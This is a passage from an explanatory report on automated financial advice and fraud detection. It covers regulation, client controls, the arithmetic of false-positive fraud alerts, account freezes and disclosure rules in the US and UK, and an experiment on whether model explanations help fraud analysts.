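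These rules apply whether a person or a program produces the advice. The EU's AI Act adds little to them, because its list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes credit scoring but not investment advice. Gamba and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed rules on conflicts of interest in advisers' algorithms but withdrew them in 2025 after the industry objected. US advisers still owe their clients a general fiduciary duty.

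A company that offers a general chatbot is usually not authorised as an investment adviser. It normally has no duty to ask about the user's debts before answering, to keep a record of why the advice was suitable, or to put the user's interests ahead of its own. Its users generally cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, as British clients of an authorised robo-adviser can. Whether a firm needs authorisation depends on what it does, not on what it calls the product. An authorised adviser that uses a chatbot to give personal recommendations still has its usual duties, and a technology company that started selling such recommendations could need authorisation.

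Regulation also affects how services question their clients. Gamba and colleagues note that short, structured questionnaires became standard partly because they produce records that supervisors can audit. Such a record can show that the firm asked about risk even if the client did not understand the question.

### The controls a client should have

A client who can only accept the recommendation or close the account has very little control. A good service would let clients do the following:

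- See the recommended portfolio and its neighbours side by side, with the amount in shares and the possible loss in pounds.
- Choose a different category, after a plain warning if the choice conflicts with something they said, such as needing the money in two years.
- Correct an answer at any time and see how the portfolio would change before confirming.
- Approve any change to their category or target mix in advance. The client in the earlier complaint, who learned from a statement that the app had moved their savings into a riskier mix, should have received a question instead.
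- Pause rebalancing, with a notice of how far the portfolio has drifted and what that does to its risk.
- Return to the previous mix without closing the account. Completed trades cannot always be undone at the old price, so the service should show the cost of going back.
- See all fees in pounds, including what the firm earns from its own funds and from uninvested cash.
- Reach a person who has the authority to change the account.
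- Leave, with any charges and likely taxes shown beforehand.

Some controls should be slower to use than others. Moving from 70% to 100% in shares during a boom, or from 70% to nothing during a crash, can do lasting damage. A service could wait a day before making such a change and tell the client what it would mean in pounds. The client should still make the final decision, and a request to stop new purchases should take effect at once.

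The firm can check whether clients understand what they have agreed to by asking a random sample, a week after sign-up, how much they would lose if shares fell by 40%. If half of those in the £5,140 portfolio answer "about £500", the explanation has failed, even if they all clicked "accept".

A firm can test for over-reliance on its advice with volunteers and no real money. Each volunteer describes their circumstances and receives a recommendation. Some of the recommendations are deliberately unsuitable, such as 80% in shares for money needed for a deposit next year. The firm counts how many volunteers accept an unsuitable portfolio and how many reject a suitable one, with the current explanation and with a new one. The new explanation is better if fewer volunteers accept unsuitable portfolios and no more of them reject suitable ones.

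## Handling fraud alerts and frozen accounts

Most customers like fraud alerts, which protect them from thieves and usually take only a few seconds to answer. Problems arise when a bank wrongly suspects a customer, holds their money and won't say why. Anyone whose account is frozen may be unable to buy food that evening, whereas a client who doubts a robo-adviser's recommendation can usually take a week to think about it.

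A freeze can last a long time. *Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) describes a house purchase in Oxfordshire that was at risk because Revolut, a digital bank, had frozen the £37,000 deposit during a "routine security review". The account stayed suspended for nearly three weeks. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports on Kyle Horn, a precious-metals dealer in San Diego, who says Bank of America suddenly closed an account with about $50,000 in it. Eighteen months later, Horn was still suing to get the money back.

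### Why most alerts concern legitimate payments

Suppose a bank handles one million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other payments:

frauds caught = 0.90 × 1,000 = 900

false positives = 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995

share of alerts that are false = 4,995 ÷ (900 + 4,995) = 85%.

The 0.5% error rate is small, but it applies to legitimate payments, which outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1. For even half of the alerts to be real fraud, the bank would have to cut the error rate to 0.09%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the system is right about 99.5% of all payments, but a system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of them.

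A real system produced a similar proportion. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) examines a large online retailer that scores each order from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The retailer automatically approves orders below 500 (82% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3%). Analysts review the rest, of which only 15% were fraudulent.

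Some customers also get more false positives than others. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) notes that many people have erratic payment patterns for good reasons. A freelancer with irregular income will probably trigger more alerts than someone who gets the same salary and pays the same bills every month.

### Moving the threshold

The bank can reduce false positives by raising the score at which it blocks a payment, but it then misses more fraud. The table adds two invented thresholds to the example, with an assumed cost to the bank of £200 for each missed fraud and £3 in staff time and lost business for each false positive.

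| Threshold | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments flagged | Share of alerts that are false | Cost of missed fraud | Cost of false positives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 1,998 | 71% | £40,000 | £6,000 | £46,000 |
| Middle | 900 | 4,995 | 85% | £20,000 | £15,000 | £35,000 |
| Low | 950 | 14,985 | 94% | £10,000 | £45,000 | £55,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle blocks about 30 more legitimate payments for each extra fraud caught, and lowering it from middle to low blocks about 200 more. On these figures, the bank would choose the middle threshold.

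The £3 average covers only the bank's own costs. If ten customers lose access to their wages for a month, most of the harm falls on them and the bank's average hardly changes. A bank that wants to count this harm has to add it to the figure separately.

The online retailer's costs lead to a similar problem. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that half of wrongly blocked shoppers pay some other way, while one in ten takes their future business elsewhere. They valued that future business at three times the current order. Blocking a legitimate $100 order therefore costs the retailer about $80 (half the sale, plus a tenth of $300). Approving a fraudulent one costs about $300, including the lost goods and possible penalties from card companies. If the retailer had to decide without further checks, it would do best to decline whenever

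chance of fraud × 300 > (1 − chance of fraud) × 80,

which means any chance above 21%. Nearly four in five of the customers just above that line would be honest.

A bank should require much stronger evidence to freeze a whole account than to stop one payment. A customer whose card is declined can often use another, but a customer whose account is frozen may have no other money and may go a month without wages.

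### From the alert to release or closure

Suppose the bank with 5,895 alerts texts the customer after each one to confirm the payment, and 4,500 of the 4,995 honest customers reply within minutes. The other 495 may have changed their number, lost their signal abroad or thought the text was a scam. Their cases go to analysts along with the 900 frauds.

A confirmation text works well against a stolen card, because the thief usually doesn't have the customer's phone. It is much weaker against authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks customers into sending the money themselves, because the victim will confirm the payment. To protect victims, the bank has to ask what the payment is for and sometimes hold it against the customer's wishes. Customers making legitimate payments then face the same questions and delays.

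Analysts can approve a payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague, who may phone the customer. Analysts in the retailer's study declined 12% of legitimate orders when they could see a fraud score. At that rate, analysts would confirm the system's mistake for about 60 of the 495 honest customers.

The consequences are worse if the bank suspects the customer rather than an outsider. It may think the customer is a money mule, someone who lets criminals move stolen money through their account. According to Credit Connect's *Financial firms shut hundreds of thousands of suspected money mule accounts* (2026), UK firms are closing suspected mule accounts in large numbers, but organised criminals are still moving money. If 1% of 200,000 closures were mistakes, 2,000 people would wrongly lose their accounts.

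An honest customer can get stuck at every step:

| Step | What the bank does | How the customer gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | Stops the payment or freezes the account | No message arrives, or it goes to an old number |
| Analyst review | Approves, declines or escalates the case | The case waits in a queue, or the analyst defers to the score |
| Contact | Asks about the payment and requests documents | The customer can't get through or doesn't know what to send |
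| Release | Restores the payment and the account | The next similar payment triggers another alert |
| Closure | Ends the contract and returns or withholds the balance | The customer has no reasons to challenge and nowhere to receive wages |

### What American examiners found in 2024

CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 34* (2024) describes customers who struggled to contact their institutions about frozen accounts. Some institutions had blocked accounts without telling the customers. Others sent a notice telling customers to write in by post, but did not explain what information would unfreeze the account. Some institutions dropped or blocked most calls from phone numbers linked to frozen accounts, or diverted them to a recording with no useful information. Customers went without their money for weeks or months.

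The CFPB called these practices unfair, which in US consumer law means that they cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by other benefits. Customers could not avoid the injury because they had no reason to expect their activity to trigger a freeze. The CFPB criticized how institutions communicated about freezes, not their decisions to freeze accounts, so a bank could fix everything the examiners listed and still freeze too many accounts.

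The institutions planned to send automatic notices explaining how to unfreeze an account, and changed their processes to let customers challenge a freeze by phone. The CFPB did not name the institutions or count the affected customers. State AG Report dates the examinations to April through December 2023, so the findings describe past practice. But according to Consumer Compliance Outlook, customers of banks supervised by the Federal Reserve were still complaining in 2024 about money held over suspected fraud. Others complained that slow investigations of errors had kept them from their funds for unreasonably long.

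### What American banks may now say

An American bank that suspects a crime may have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Federal law forbids the bank from giving the customer the report or any information that would reveal it exists. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026) explains that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file reports.

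FinCEN and four banking regulators issued that statement on 2 September 2026, as Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)* explains. The statement clarifies that the secrecy covers the report but not the underlying facts, transactions and documents, so a bank can discuss a suspicious transaction with the customer who made it. Banking Dive adds that banks can tell customers about restrictions and closures, say that they rejected a deposit because of suspected fraud, and ask for information about the customer.

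The statement removes a common excuse for saying nothing, but it doesn't change the law. It permits banks to explain a freeze without requiring them to. If a bank still refuses, the customer can cite the statement but has no new right to an explanation.

### What British banks must now say

British customers have more specific rights, which vary with what the bank has done. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require a bank that blocks a card over suspected fraud to give the customer its reasons beforehand or, if it can't, immediately afterwards. The bank must unblock or replace the card as soon as practicable once those reasons no longer apply.

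Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to delay certain payments within the UK for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer. By the end of the business day after it receives the payment order, the bank must establish those grounds and tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information it needs.

The FCA says that reasonable grounds need a factual basis and that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. An alert that shows only that a payment is out of character therefore justifies further enquiry but not, by itself, a delay under this power. The bank must send the payment as soon as it establishes that it should, even if that takes only an hour. It must also cover interest and charges that the delay directly causes, but not wider losses, so a homebuyer might recover a late-payment charge but not the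 cost of losing the house.

The four-day limit applies to delayed payments but not to suspended accounts, and it does not apply when the bank suspects the payer. The bank may then have to ask the National Crime Agency for permission before it moves the money. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal starts a further 31-day wait, which a court can extend.

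New rules on closing accounts took effect in April 2026 (Starling Insights, *ICYMI*, 2026), following a public row over the closure of the politician Nigel Farage's accounts. *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* generally require a bank to give 90 days' notice and reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. They apply to open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. Most customers with older accounts still get two months' notice and have no equivalent right to reasons.

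The bank does not have to give notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account in connection with a serious crime. The government's draft had required a reasonable belief, which is harder to establish. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) says the government lowered the threshold after firms objected that the original would be too difficult to meet alongside other financial crime laws. That is a fair reason, but an honest customer wrongly flagged by a fraud system as a money mule may now get neither notice nor reasons.

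That customer can still complain. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Bank account closures* tells firms that the ombudsman will usually consider a clear explanation of the closure and the evidence for it. But the bank first has eight weeks to respond, a long time for a customer to be without their savings.

### When silence is justified

A bank does not know which customers it has wrongly flagged until it has checked, so it has to choose one rule for what to tell everyone it flags, knowing that many of them are honest.

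Secrecy about suspicious activity reports justifies hiding the report, but not the freeze or the payment that led to it. In the United States, this secrecy applies even after the bank has cleared the customer.

Under the British ban on tipping off suspects, staff commit an offence if they reveal that the bank has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or planned, and this is likely to prejudice an investigation. The FCA also says that a bank should not notify a payer about a delay if it comes to suspect them of taking part in the fraud. These limits can justify telling an honest customer nothing while the bank suspects them, but not when the bank has made no report and suspects only that the customer is a victim.

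Banks also fear teaching criminals how to avoid detection. This fear justifies withholding the model's thresholds and rules, and it makes some good credit explanations unsuitable for fraud. For example, telling a refused borrower that they would have been approved with a card balance £700 lower encourages them to pay off debt, but telling a thief that a payment under £2,000 would have been allowed encourages them to split a £3,000 payment into two smaller ones.

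A fraud notice can instead say what evidence would show that the payment was genuine. The customer who took an invoice and passport to the branch after paying a builder could have received this:

"We have stopped your payment of £2,300 to J. Mason Building and restricted your account. Please send us the invoice and a photo of your passport. A member of staff who can lift the restriction will look at both by 5pm tomorrow. You can speak to them on this number."

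The notice does not reveal any threshold or whether the bank has filed a report. A thief learns only that the bank stopped the payment, which they would discover anyway. The bank should use similar wording whether or not it has filed a report, as far as the law permits. If it explained only the cases that looked innocent, suspects would recognize its silence as a warning.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

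The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, but this category excludes systems used to detect fraud. The category therefore does not require a bank to meet the Article 14 rules on human oversight for a model it uses only to detect fraud, and a customer whose account is frozen cannot use the category to demand an explanation under Article 86.

If software freezes an account without anyone reviewing the case, the GDPR may entitle the customer to human intervention. But the exception for automated decisions authorised by law could apply, since the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as one purpose for which the law may authorise them.

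Criminals can exploit explanations, which is a reason to limit what customers can learn. But the exclusion goes further than secrecy requires, because it also exempts banks from designing screens that help their own analysts notice mistakes. A bank can follow Article 14 voluntarily without revealing anything to criminals.

### Whether explanations help fraud analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the payments-fraud firm Feedzai tested this with three of the retailer's professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed 500 past orders in each of seven conditions. They first saw only the order details, then also the model's fraud score, and finally a list of the six inputs that had most affected the score. The lists came from three common feature attribution methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME). For comparison, the researchers also made lists from random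 inputs and irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in an order's timestamp.

| What analysts saw | Average time per order | Revenue lost through errors | Legitimate orders declined | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 79 seconds | 9.5% | 18.7% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 51 seconds | 8.9% | 12.0% | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP | 67 seconds | 9.7% | 10.6% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 66 seconds | 10.0% | 12.1% | 40.5% |
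| With LIME | 58 seconds | 11.6% | 8.0% | 38.7% |
| With random inputs | 56 seconds | 9.0% | 10.0% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant inputs | 62 seconds | 9.7% | 9.5% | 29.9% |

The score made analysts faster and reduced the share of legitimate orders they declined, without reducing the fraud they caught. Much of the time saved came from sending fewer cases to a senior analyst (2.2% instead of 5.9%). The researchers counted each of these referrals as ten minutes. Lost revenue barely changed, because a missed fraud costs the retailer much more than a declined legitimate order.

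Explanations slowed the analysts down again and did not significantly improve their decisions. The apparent drop in fraud caught was not significant either, since each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Even so, analysts felt certain of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. They rated the random and irrelevant lists as poor information, yet performed about as well with them as with the real explanations.

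*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same analysts, suggested that explanations improved accuracy. It used an artificial mix in which half the orders were fraudulent, and it counted every error equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed both, along with other parts of the design, and the benefit disappeared. A bank testing an explanation tool should therefore use its real fraud rate and the real cost of each error.

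The study included only three analysts at one retailer, so it cannot settle the question for every bank. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. But newer work on loan decisions, such as the 2025 experiment by He and colleagues, also found that explanations made people more willing to follow advice without making them significantly more accurate.

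The analysts wanted to know how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions, and they wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant details so that they would not have to scan the whole order. Explanations might also help an analyst decide what to ask, though the experiment did not test this use. For example, if a new device raised the score, the analyst could ask whether the customer had just bought a phone.

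### Service standards that limit the harm

A bank should tell the customer about a freeze on the same day, unless the law forbids it, and have a person review the case by the end of the next business day. Britain's limit of four business days for delayed payments is a sensible maximum for other freezes too, unless the bank is waiting for the authorities. After that, somebody more senior should have to renew the freeze and record why, so that an account doesn't stay frozen because nobody has looked at it again.

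The bank should also freeze as little money as possible. India's central bank has proposed freezing only the disputed funds in suspected cyber fraud cases and giving customers 20 days to prove that the transactions were genuine, according to Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?*. Under this proposal, a customer with £2,400 in an account and a suspected £600 transfer could still use £1,800.

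When the whole balance is in doubt, the bank could allow a fixed weekly amount for food and rent where the law permits. The Proceeds of Crime Act already lets British banks make payments below a set amount from a suspect account without asking the National Crime Agency. If a bank allowed £200 a week for two weeks on 100 frozen accounts, and half of the holders turned out to be criminals, it would risk £20,000, and the 50 honest holders could still pay for essentials.

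Customers also need to reach a person who can release the account. The FCA says banks will probably need a real-time human contact, such as a phone line or branch staff, to support customers whose payments they delay. Staff can do little to help if they can only read out the account's status. The branch manager who could see that the builder's invoice was genuine needed the power to lift the block or a direct line to someone who had it.

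Employing such people need not cost much compared with the fraud a bank prevents. In the example, 1,395 cases remained after the text messages. Handling them at 15 minutes each and £25 an hour would cost about £8,700, while the 900 frauds would have cost £180,000.

The FCA expects firms to record why each payment was delayed, how long the delay lasted, the payment's value, whether it eventually went through, and whether the customer was vulnerable. A bank should keep the same records for frozen accounts and look at the longest cases as well as the average. If it lifts 990 freezes within an hour and leaves 10 in place for a month, the average is only about eight hours. The bank can also freeze a few test accounts, have employees call as ordinary customers using only the information in the notice, and time how long they take to reach someone who can release the money.
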